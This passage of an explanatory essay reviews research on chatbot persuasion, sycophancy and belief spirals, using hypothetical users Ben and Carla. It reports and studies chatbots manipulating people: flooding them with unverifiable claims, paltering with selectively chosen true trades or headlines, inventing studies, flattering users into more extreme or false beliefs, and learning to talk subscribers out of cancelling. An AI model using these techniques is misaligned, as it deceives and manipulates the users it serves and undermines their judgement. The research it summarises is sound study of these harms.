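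*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI, didn't close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater.

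The limit on length and speed reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. At 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, a listener has less than half a minute for each, including time to read and reply. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

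This makes it harder to classify what the chatbots were doing. They mostly offered evidence, which is how rational persuasion works. But nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so someone who comes away convinced has reasoned about what they read but taken most of it on trust.

### How much remains later

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after the same period. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

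*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports, by contrast, that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgements was larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversation. The experiment had only about 50 participants, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The effect of persuasion can fade even if a person learns nothing new about the issue, because they may forget the chatbot's arguments or drift back to their friends' view. The correction in Costello and colleagues' experiments is therefore better evidence than any of these follow-ups that people respond to evidence.

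A change in opinion is also a poor guide to what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found no correlation between how far they moved opinions and how far they changed behaviour. In a second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition.

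### Whose view does the listener end up with?

Persuasion moves people towards the persuader's view, while sycophancy strengthens the views they already hold. The political experiments are good examples of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with them that the policy was bad.

We can't always tell which process is at work from the direction of the change, because persuaders often talk to people who already agree with them. In the American election experiment, the chatbots made supporters of their candidate slightly more likely to say they would vote. A more reliable test is to ask what the same chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view. If Ben had arrived convinced that trading courses were a swindle, the company's chatbot would still have argued for the course.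 A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with Carla even if she had arrived convinced that nobody can predict the market.

Ben's chatbot persuaded him, but whether it also manipulated him depends on which trades it showed him. Suppose the course's past students had made 400 trades, of which 180 made money, and the chatbot showed him 12 of the 180. All 12 were real, but the selection hid what Ben most needed to know, that most of the trades lost money. This is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, and it is manipulative even though Ben was thinking carefully. Economists who study "Bayesian persuasion" have shown that choosing what information to reveal can steer even a perfectly rational listener.

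Ben might give up his belief after seeing all 400 trades, or after learning that the seller had set up the chatbot, but these would be different kinds of response. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among academic economists, so distrust made people less willing to accept claims that were probably right. Ben could likewise reject the course because he disliked being sold to, without looking at any of the missing trades.

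He might also refuse to accept the full record. By then he might have paid £2,000 for the course and recommended it to his sister, so admitting the mistake would be expensive and embarrassing. Persuasion would still explain how he formed the belief, but motivated reasoning would better explain why he kept it.

### A false idea that nobody planned

Suppose instead that Ben asks an ordinary chatbot, with no instructions about trading, whether anything predicts share prices. The chatbot invents a study showing that prices rise before a full moon, and Ben believes it. He has expressed no view, so the chatbot isn't agreeing with him. Nobody chose the conclusion either, and another user who asked the same question might get a different answer. The false claim is an error, like a wrong date in an encyclopaedia, and Ben would probably drop the belief once he found out that the study didn't exist.

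The same conversation can need different labels as it continues. If Ben says he is doubtful and the chatbot invents two more studies to convince him, it is now defending a fixed conclusion, and the conversation has become persuasion even though nobody asked the chatbot to persuade him. If Ben is delighted and the chatbot starts calling his lunar trading plan brilliant, it has become sycophantic. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's case report may have experienced a similar shift, if her chatbot first suggested that she had supernatural powers and then agreed with her once she believed it.

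Training can also lead a chatbot to argue for a fixed conclusion. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping subscribers, it might learn to talk people out of cancelling even if no one instructed it to, so reading its instructions wouldn't reveal this. A researcher would have to ask it the same question while posing as a range of users, some keen to cancel and some keen to stay, and see whether it kept arguing for the same answer.

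We can't tell from these experiments how often chatbots introduce false ideas unprompted, or how strongly people come to believe them, because the researchers gave every persuasive chatbot a goal. The closest evidence is that Gemini used a manipulative technique in 8.8% of replies without being instructed to, but even then it had a conclusion to argue for. Listeners rarely notice inaccurate claims, which suggests that an accidental falsehood could be as convincing as a planned one.

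### Ten minutes and several weeks

The people in the case reports talked to chatbots for days or months, while most of these experiments measured a single conversation lasting less than 15 minutes. Repeated conversations might have a cumulative effect even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation adds 2 points to someone's belief and that a tenth of the total gain wears off every day. One conversation would leave less than 0.1 of a point after a month, but a conversation every day would raise the belief by about 19 points in that time. But the tenth conversation might add nothing because the person has heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether effects accumulate among the questions for future research.

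The participants also differ from the people in the case reports. They were paid volunteers, the researchers usually chose the topic, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who was already close to certain. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night has chosen to do so, may trust it more than a volunteer would, and is often talking about their own life. These differences could bias the results in different directions. A volunteer has little reason to resist an argument about a policy they hardly care about, so a short experiment could overstate how easily people change beliefs that matter to them.

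Rare reactions also have little effect on averages. If one person in 10,000 developed a delusion in response to a persuasive chatbot, an experiment with 77,000 participants would include about eight of them. Even if all eight went from 0 to 100 on the belief scale, they would raise the average by about 0.01 points. The researchers would have to look for such people individually, and a survey about tax policy or immigration is unlikely to identify them.

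Longer experiments would raise an ethical problem. Costello and colleagues corrected the false beliefs straight away because it would have been wrong to send people home with them, so they couldn't find out how long the beliefs would have lasted. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing a harmless conclusion. For example, volunteers could spend two months using a chatbot that quietly favours one of two equally good exercise plans. Researchers would measure their preferences every week, then show them evidence that the other plan is just as good. This would show whether the effects of repeated persuasion build up, and whether a belief several weeks old is harder to correct than one ten minutes old.

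## Motivated reasoning and the search for confirmation

Carla, whom nobody was trying to persuade, asked a chatbot why her trading method works, but not whether it does. She may have done so because she wants it to pay off her debts, which would be motivated reasoning. But people with no stake in an idea also tend to test it by looking for cases that fit. People often call both habits "confirmation bias", though they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

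### How a wish steers reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that what people want to believe affects which memories and rules of thumb they use, and so what they conclude. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall her good marks more easily than her bad ones, and come up with a theory about why people with her personality succeed. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she could also have argued for the opposite conclusion.

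But people can't believe whatever they want. Kunda thought that they try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they find enough to support it. A student who has failed every exam for two years will struggle to build a case that she will succeed, however much she wants to.

Kunda also reviewed experiments in which researchers gave people a reason to be accurate, for example by telling them they would have to justify their judgements to others. These people relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, the warning helped only if people heard it before they saw the evidence. If the same is true of Carla, a promise to explain her method to a sceptical friend would have helped more in the first week than it would now. Wanting to be accurate also doesn't help people who don't know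 a better way to reason. Carla could very much want the right answer and still not realise that she needs to count her failures.

### Testing an idea without wanting it to be true

Suppose a man suspects that milk gives him a stomach ache. The obvious test is to drink a glass and wait. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) calls this a positive test, because he is checking a case where his idea predicts a stomach ache. He might run it even if he loves milk and hopes he is wrong.

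Klayman and Ha show that positive testing is often a good strategy. If the man drinks milk and feels fine, he learns that his idea is mistaken. But the strategy can fail when an idea is too narrow. If all dairy products upset his stomach, every glass of milk will make it ache, and he will grow surer that milk alone is to blame until he happens to eat cheese. People make the same kind of mistake in a well-known puzzle about number sequences.

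Positive testing explains only some of what Carla might do. Suppose she waited for the next 20 days on which her method predicted a rise, and prices rose on 11 of them. She might be pleased to be right more than half the time. But if prices rise on 55% of all days, her method has added nothing, and she would have to check the other days to find this out. Failing to check them would be an honest mistake. Asking the chatbot to explain last Tuesday's success is different, because she picked Tuesday knowing that the method had worked. A test chosen this way can never show a failure, so choosing it looks more like wishful thinking, though a beginner might also do so out of ignorance.

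### Why the two look alike from outside

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing and its methods better. Lord and colleagues reported that the two sides were further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

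Later researchers confirmed the lopsided ratings more clearly than the growing division. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people showed substantial bias in judging essays on two controversial issues. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, found that mixed evidence seldom moved people from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

Prior beliefs could explain why both sides rated the studies as they did, even if neither side was influenced by wanting to be right. A doctor who reads a study claiming that smoking protects the lungs will look hard for a mistake, and she should, because everything else she knows makes a mistake likely. Someone who has long believed, for what seem good reasons, that the death penalty deters crime is in a similar position when a study finds otherwise. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the evidence for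 motivated reasoning in this way, and some theorists decided that nobody could settle the dispute.

Watching how people reason doesn't settle it either, because the doctor would also do what participants did in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996): spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker.

To isolate the effect of a wish, researchers would have to change what people want without changing what they believe. For example, they could promise a random half of their participants £50 if a company's shares rise, then give everyone the same mixed report about the company. If the participants who were promised money found the good news more convincing, the wish would be the cause, since both groups started with the same information. Researchers can't run this experiment on Carla because she already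 had both the wish and the belief.

### Justifications on request

If Kunda is right that people need a plausible justification, the effort required to find one matters. On her own, Carla might have run out of excuses after a few weeks of failed predictions. A book about trading could give her general grounds for optimism, but it couldn't explain why her method failed on Thursday. A chatbot can use the details she has given it to write an explanation in seconds, and can write another if she finds a flaw in the first.

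The explanations may be true. The chatbot might tell her that Thursday's fall followed a surprise interest-rate decision, which no method based on past prices could have foreseen. A dispassionate observer might well accept that, but after 20 such explanations the method has still failed 20 times.

This is an inference from Kunda's account, which is much older than chatbots. The chatbot could write the case against Carla's method just as quickly, so a lot depends on whether she asks for it or the chatbot offers it unasked.

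### Narrow questions from people with little at stake

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of how people look things up. In one study, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they weren't sure about, then wrote a search term to learn more. The more people leaned towards thinking it healthy, the more they tended to search for benefits rather than risks. The correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result.

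Most of these people seem to have been seeking confirmation without meaning to. But Kunda's student also thinks she is being objective, so people's accounts of their motives can't rule out a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The habit is also far from universal. When Leung and Urminsky set the topics themselves, including bitcoin and nuclear energy, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24, and between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way or the other.

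A slanted search can still have a large effect on the person who makes it. In six experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for a phrase such as "nuclear energy is good" or its opposite. Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their searches by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). Another 251 people all saw the same results but believed that different phrases had produced them, and their opinions didn't differ. The difference in the six experiments therefore came from what people read, not from the wording of the search.

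Chatbot answers had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two slanted queries. On three of the four topics, the gap between the two groups was about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. The study used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and participants read a single reply instead of having a conversation.

According to Scientific American, warning people that their search terms were slanted made little difference to their final opinions. Showing them broader results worked better, and they rated these just as useful and relevant as narrower ones. People who badly wanted a particular answer might have dismissed the extra results, so most participants probably had no strong preference. This isn't surprising because most of the tests were about caffeine, but Carla has much more at stake.

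### Reasons and praise

In these studies, the slant came from the question. Other researchers have told chatbots to take the user's side whatever the question. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their view, some with a version instructed to question it, and some with a version with no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

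Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating version made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without instructions didn't make attitudes significantly more extreme. These changes are small, but each came from one short conversation about an issue on which many Americans had already made up their minds.

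The third experiment separated the facts a chatbot supplied from its approval. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, the chatbot's agreement made no difference to how extreme their attitudes were. Approval mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. We should expect these results if people need a justification before they can believe what they want to believe. But someone with no wish to believe either side would also become surer after hearing only one side's facts.

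Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied quarrels instead of politics. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*. Participants also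 imagined a conflict, but the researchers told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The table gives the average effect of taking the participant's side, on seven-point scales.

| Conflict | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
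| Real | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. Participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75% after a disagreeing one.

People have little reason to want to be in the right in an imagined quarrel. Yet a chatbot's agreement made about twice as much difference in the first experiment with imagined quarrels as it did when people discussed their own, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a strong wish to be right. The effect may have been smaller for real quarrels because people know far more about a quarrel they lived through.

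### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. They left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a 1,099-person study of conflicts, included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person in the conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. Criticism may therefore account for a good part of the effects in the table.

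*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared a chatbot's advice with no advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to give away or what to predict about the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no conversation. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

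Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the chatbot's advice outweighed its bias. Someone who leans towards buying shares might hear five arguments for buying and three against, and only the three against might be new to them. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

Both sets of findings could be right, since an agreeable chatbot may leave people worse off than a frank one would but better off than if they had asked nobody. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just learned about each decision, and their debts didn't depend on the answer. Carla has had weeks to ask for more arguments for her side, and she already knows some of those against it.

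### Do people choose agreement?

People seem to choose agreement over being challenged. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without saying which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. These people were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

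However, people who dislike being challenged don't necessarily want as much agreement as possible. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and tested whether each kept to the truth when a user repeatedly pushed it towards another answer. The version told to put accuracy first was accurate 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

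Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions above the standard one. Which version they talked to made no clear difference to how often they changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

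Most people who use a chatbot never make a choice like this. The developer decides how much the chatbot agrees with them, and they may not recognise its responses as agreement. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones were highly biased.

Getting used to a chatbot's agreement may also change how people feel about their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with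 a sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that making someone close to them understand their situation would take slightly more effort.

These effects are small, and three weeks of affirmation didn't make people more certain of their views than three weeks with the neutral chatbot. But they matter for someone like Carla, because a friend is the person most likely to ask how often her method fails.

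### Who is responsible?

If Carla told a chatbot, "Give me the best case for my method, and leave out the problems," she would be choosing a one-sided answer and would bear much of the responsibility for believing it. Instead, she asks why her method works. If the chatbot answers without mentioning that she hasn't tested it properly, it gives her a one-sided answer she didn't ask for, and the developer is more to blame. Many users fall between these two cases. They choose to return to an agreeable chatbot because they feel understood, but they don't realise what it leaves out, so their choice doesn't excuse the developer.

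Fortune (2026) quotes 2024 research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that found human preference judgements probably cause part of chatbots' sycophancy. A rater who prefers one reply to another hasn't agreed, on Carla's behalf, to weeks of flattering answers, so these judgements are a weak defence for developers who say they are only supplying what people like. Leung and Urminsky also found that broader answers did more good than warnings. If that holds for chatbots more widely, developers are better placed than users to fix the problem.

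Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will reduce sycophancy, because people trust sycophantic chatbots more and want to use them again. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test for it before releasing a model. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried about the market. They compared their standard chatbot with 54 other models and found that it was about as sycophantic as the average, and they found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. But a stable level of sycophancy can still be harmful, and competition could keep it roughly where it is now if users dislike both frank and fawning chatbots.

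### When Carla's belief becomes something more

Carla's questions alone don't show that a wish is influencing her reasoning, but her reaction to information she didn't ask for could help show it. Suppose the chatbot tells her that 58 of her last 100 predictions were wrong. If she had only been asking narrow questions out of habit, she would probably be surprised and start to doubt her method. If a wish is influencing her, she is more likely to accept the 42 successes without question and ask the chatbot to explain away the 58 failures. A strong prior belief could lead her to do the same, so a change in her circumstances might be more revealing. If an aunt paid off her debts and her confidence then faded, with no new evidence about the method, her confidence had probably depended on the wish.

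Her belief would become an overvalued idea if it came to dominate her life, even if she grew no surer of it. Her wish to get out of debt is easy to understand, but she might leave her job to trade, borrow against her flat and stop seeing anyone who doubted her, while still sometimes admitting that the method might not work. The term would then fit well, at least for psychiatrists who don't require other people to share the belief.

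It would look like a delusion if she remained completely certain whatever the evidence. For example, her brother, whom she trusts, might go through her account statements with her when she was calm and rested, and she might conclude that the bank had rewritten the figures to test her. Refusing to give up after heavy losses isn't enough, since many gamblers do that. Someone who reasons from a wish still tries to find a justification that an outsider would accept, and an outsider could accept blaming a surprise interest-rate decision but not blaming the bank. Whether an outsider would accept her explanation isn't decisive, because people with delusions also try to reconcile their beliefs with the evidence, and a chatbot can make a strange reason sound ordinary.

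A motive doesn't rule out a delusion either, since a wish can help sustain one. Carla's debts make her belief so easy to understand that a doctor might look no further. The doctor should still ask how much she has been sleeping.

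## How agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner

Carla badly wanted her trading method to work, but someone with no such wish, and no illness, could have a similar conversation and end up just as wrong. Two groups of researchers have shown this mathematically. Each modeled a user who follows the rules of probability exactly and talks to a chatbot that tends to agree with her, then worked out what she would come to believe.

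### Multiplying the odds

A perfect reasoner uses Bayes's rule to determine how far evidence should shift a belief. She multiplies the odds that the belief is true by how many times more likely the evidence would be if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a woman reaches a station thinking her train is equally likely to be late or to have already left. The platform is empty, which is three times as likely if the train has left. Her odds that it has left rise from even to three to one, so she should be 75% sure that she has missed it.

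The rule works only if she is right about how the evidence reached her. If a guard had just sent everyone to another platform, she could infer nothing about the train from the empty platform.

### Twelve agreeable replies

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, give the example of a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but she starts at even odds. Each round of conversation has four steps:

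1. The user states a view, choosing it in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being worrying. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot mentions one headline. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply offers whatever best supports the view she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
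4. The user updates her belief by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

A worrying headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. One worrying reply makes her 60% sure of the danger, and two make her 69% sure. A reassuring reply divides the odds by 1.5, so it cancels out a worrying one. Once worrying replies outnumber reassuring ones by 12, her odds are about 130 to one, and she is more than 99% sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous.

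This would rarely happen with an impartial chatbot. Reassuring headlines outnumber worrying ones, and the chance that the worrying ones ever lead by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, an early run of worrying headlines makes more of them likely. Once she is 60% sure of the danger, she voices that fear 60% of the time, the chatbot supports it, and she becomes surer and voices it more often. The chatbot would have supported the opposite view if she had stated it, so it isn't steering her towards a particular conclusion.

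Researchers use "delusional spiral" for rising confidence in a false belief over a chatbot conversation, though the belief need not be a clinical delusion. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, and counted a spiral as "catastrophic" when the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. Catastrophic spirals were clearly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and at 100% they occurred in half of the conversations. Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found a rate of 44.5% when 80% of replies were sycophantic.

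Invented evidence accounts for only part of this. Another simulated chatbot made up headlines at random, ignoring what the user had said. It misled fewer of the trusting users at every level, because its mistakes didn't follow the user's opinion and so didn't build on one another.

### Why true statements can still mislead

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to real headlines but still let it choose which of the two to mention. This reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased.

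In their headline example, at least one of the two headlines is worrying 64% of the time, so a chatbot that always looks for agreement can truthfully support the user's fear that often, compared with 40% for an impartial one. If she says that vaccines are safe, it gives her a worrying headline only when both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time. While she is equally likely to voice either view, these figures average 40%, so at first she sees the same mixture an impartial chatbot would give her. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the danger, she voices it so often that worrying replies become more likely than reassuring ones. Three more worrying replies than reassuring ones are enough to take her past that point. These probabilities give her roughly a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, although nobody has told her anything untrue.

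Her mistake is to treat a selected headline as if the chatbot had picked it at random. If she knew that it always looked for agreement, a worrying headline in reply to her fear should multiply her odds by only about 1.3, because the chatbot would probably have found one either way. A reassuring headline should count for more than usual, dividing her odds by 2.25, because it would mean both headlines were reassuring. The chatbot that sold Ben a trading course by showing him only winning trades relied on the same mistake. Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the case for conspiracy theories but did not make it harmless.

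### Warning the user

In the next simulation, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often, so she updated her beliefs about both the vaccines and the chatbot after each reply. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

| Chatbot's evidence | User | How often she became 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes invented | Trusting | Increasingly often as sycophancy rose, up to half of conversations |
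| Always true | Trusting | Less often, but still increasingly as sycophancy rose |
| Sometimes invented | Warned | Far less often; above the rate for an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic |
| Always true | Warned | Less often than a trusting user; above the rate for an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic |

When the chatbot invented evidence, moderate sycophancy was more dangerous to the warned user than extreme sycophancy. If nearly every reply agreed with her, she soon noticed and stopped relying on the chatbot. She learned almost nothing about vaccines and her belief stayed near 50%, which is better than being sure of a falsehood. The truthful chatbot misled her more often than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

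Someone who knows the trick can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a well-known result in economics. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* describes a prosecutor who designs a test and must report its result honestly to a judge. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor makes the test come out positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A positive result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts 60 people, even though she knows how the test works and that only 30 are guilty.

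But the judge isn't mistaken about anything. When she convicts, she correctly believes that the chance of guilt is 50%. The warned user is in a similar position, because her beliefs about the chatbot allow for what it is really doing. When she is 99% sure, she is wrong about one time in 100. If she starts at even odds, she can therefore become 99% sure of a falsehood in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Konigsberg's warned users did so in fewer than 0.2%.

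The trusting user has no such protection, and the simulations show large effects only for her. The paper's title calls her an ideal Bayesian, which is generous, because she gives no weight to the possibility of sycophancy and so could never discover it, however often the chatbot agreed with her. She reasons flawlessly from each reply but is mistaken about how the chatbot produces them. Many sensible people could make the same mistake about a chatbot that is usually reliable.

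Real users who become suspicious may not reason as well as the warned user does. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy. So did Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy discounted what the chatbot told them, while others accepted the flattery or even liked it.

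### Evidence made to fit a guess

The second model, from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), has a subtler kind of agreement. The chatbot produces the sort of evidence one would expect to see if the user's guess were correct, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence available. The user takes this for evidence about the world, so she is using her own guess to confirm itself.

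Suppose 100 people are each 70% sure that vaccines are safe, and each states a view to the chatbot. The chatbot then gives each person a reassuring or a worrying headline, in the proportions one would expect if that person's view were right. About 70 people say that vaccines are safe, and 42 of them get a reassuring headline and 28 a worrying one. The other 30 say that vaccines are dangerous, and 12 of them get a reassuring headline and 18 a worrying one. The 54 people who see a reassuring headline become 78% sure of safety and the 46 who see a worrying one drop to 61%, so the average is still 70%.

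Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens. If p(h | d₀) is the user's belief in a hypothesis h after some initial evidence d₀, and d₁ is what the chatbot then provides, the result is:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

In the proof, the user updates by dividing by the overall probability of seeing d₁, which she calculates by weighting each hypothesis by her belief in it. She states hypotheses in proportion to her belief, and the chatbot draws its evidence from the one she states, so d₁ appears with that same probability. The two probabilities cancel when averaged over all the evidence she might receive, so her average belief afterward equals the belief she started with.

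Yet each person grows more confident as the conversations continue. About 70 of the 100 will become sure that vaccines are safe, and about 30 that they are dangerous. The split would be the same if vaccines were dangerous, since the facts about vaccines never enter the conversations. With an honest source, nearly everyone would arrive at the truth, because evidence from the real world tends to favour the true hypothesis.

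The fixed average depends on this particular kind of agreement. If the chatbot had supported every stated view, as the fully sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model does, the average in the example would have risen from 70% to about 73% after one reply. That chatbot also pushes a group towards whichever view is already more popular.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

To test their prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4 and 6, told them that the sequence followed a hidden rule, and let them ask whether other sequences followed it too. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of 29 people got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 got there eventually. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed something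 narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and tested sequences like 8-10-12, which fit both rules. Those who were right first time had tried far more sequences that contradicted their guess.

In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot supplied the sequences. Each of the 557 participants saw 2-4-6, then two more sequences. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of GPT-5.1, four of which appear in the table.

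| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, with instructions to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically, led 11.8% of people to the rule.

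People who saw confirming sequences became more confident, even if they had the rule wrong, while those who saw contradicting or random sequences became less confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they could tell they had failed.

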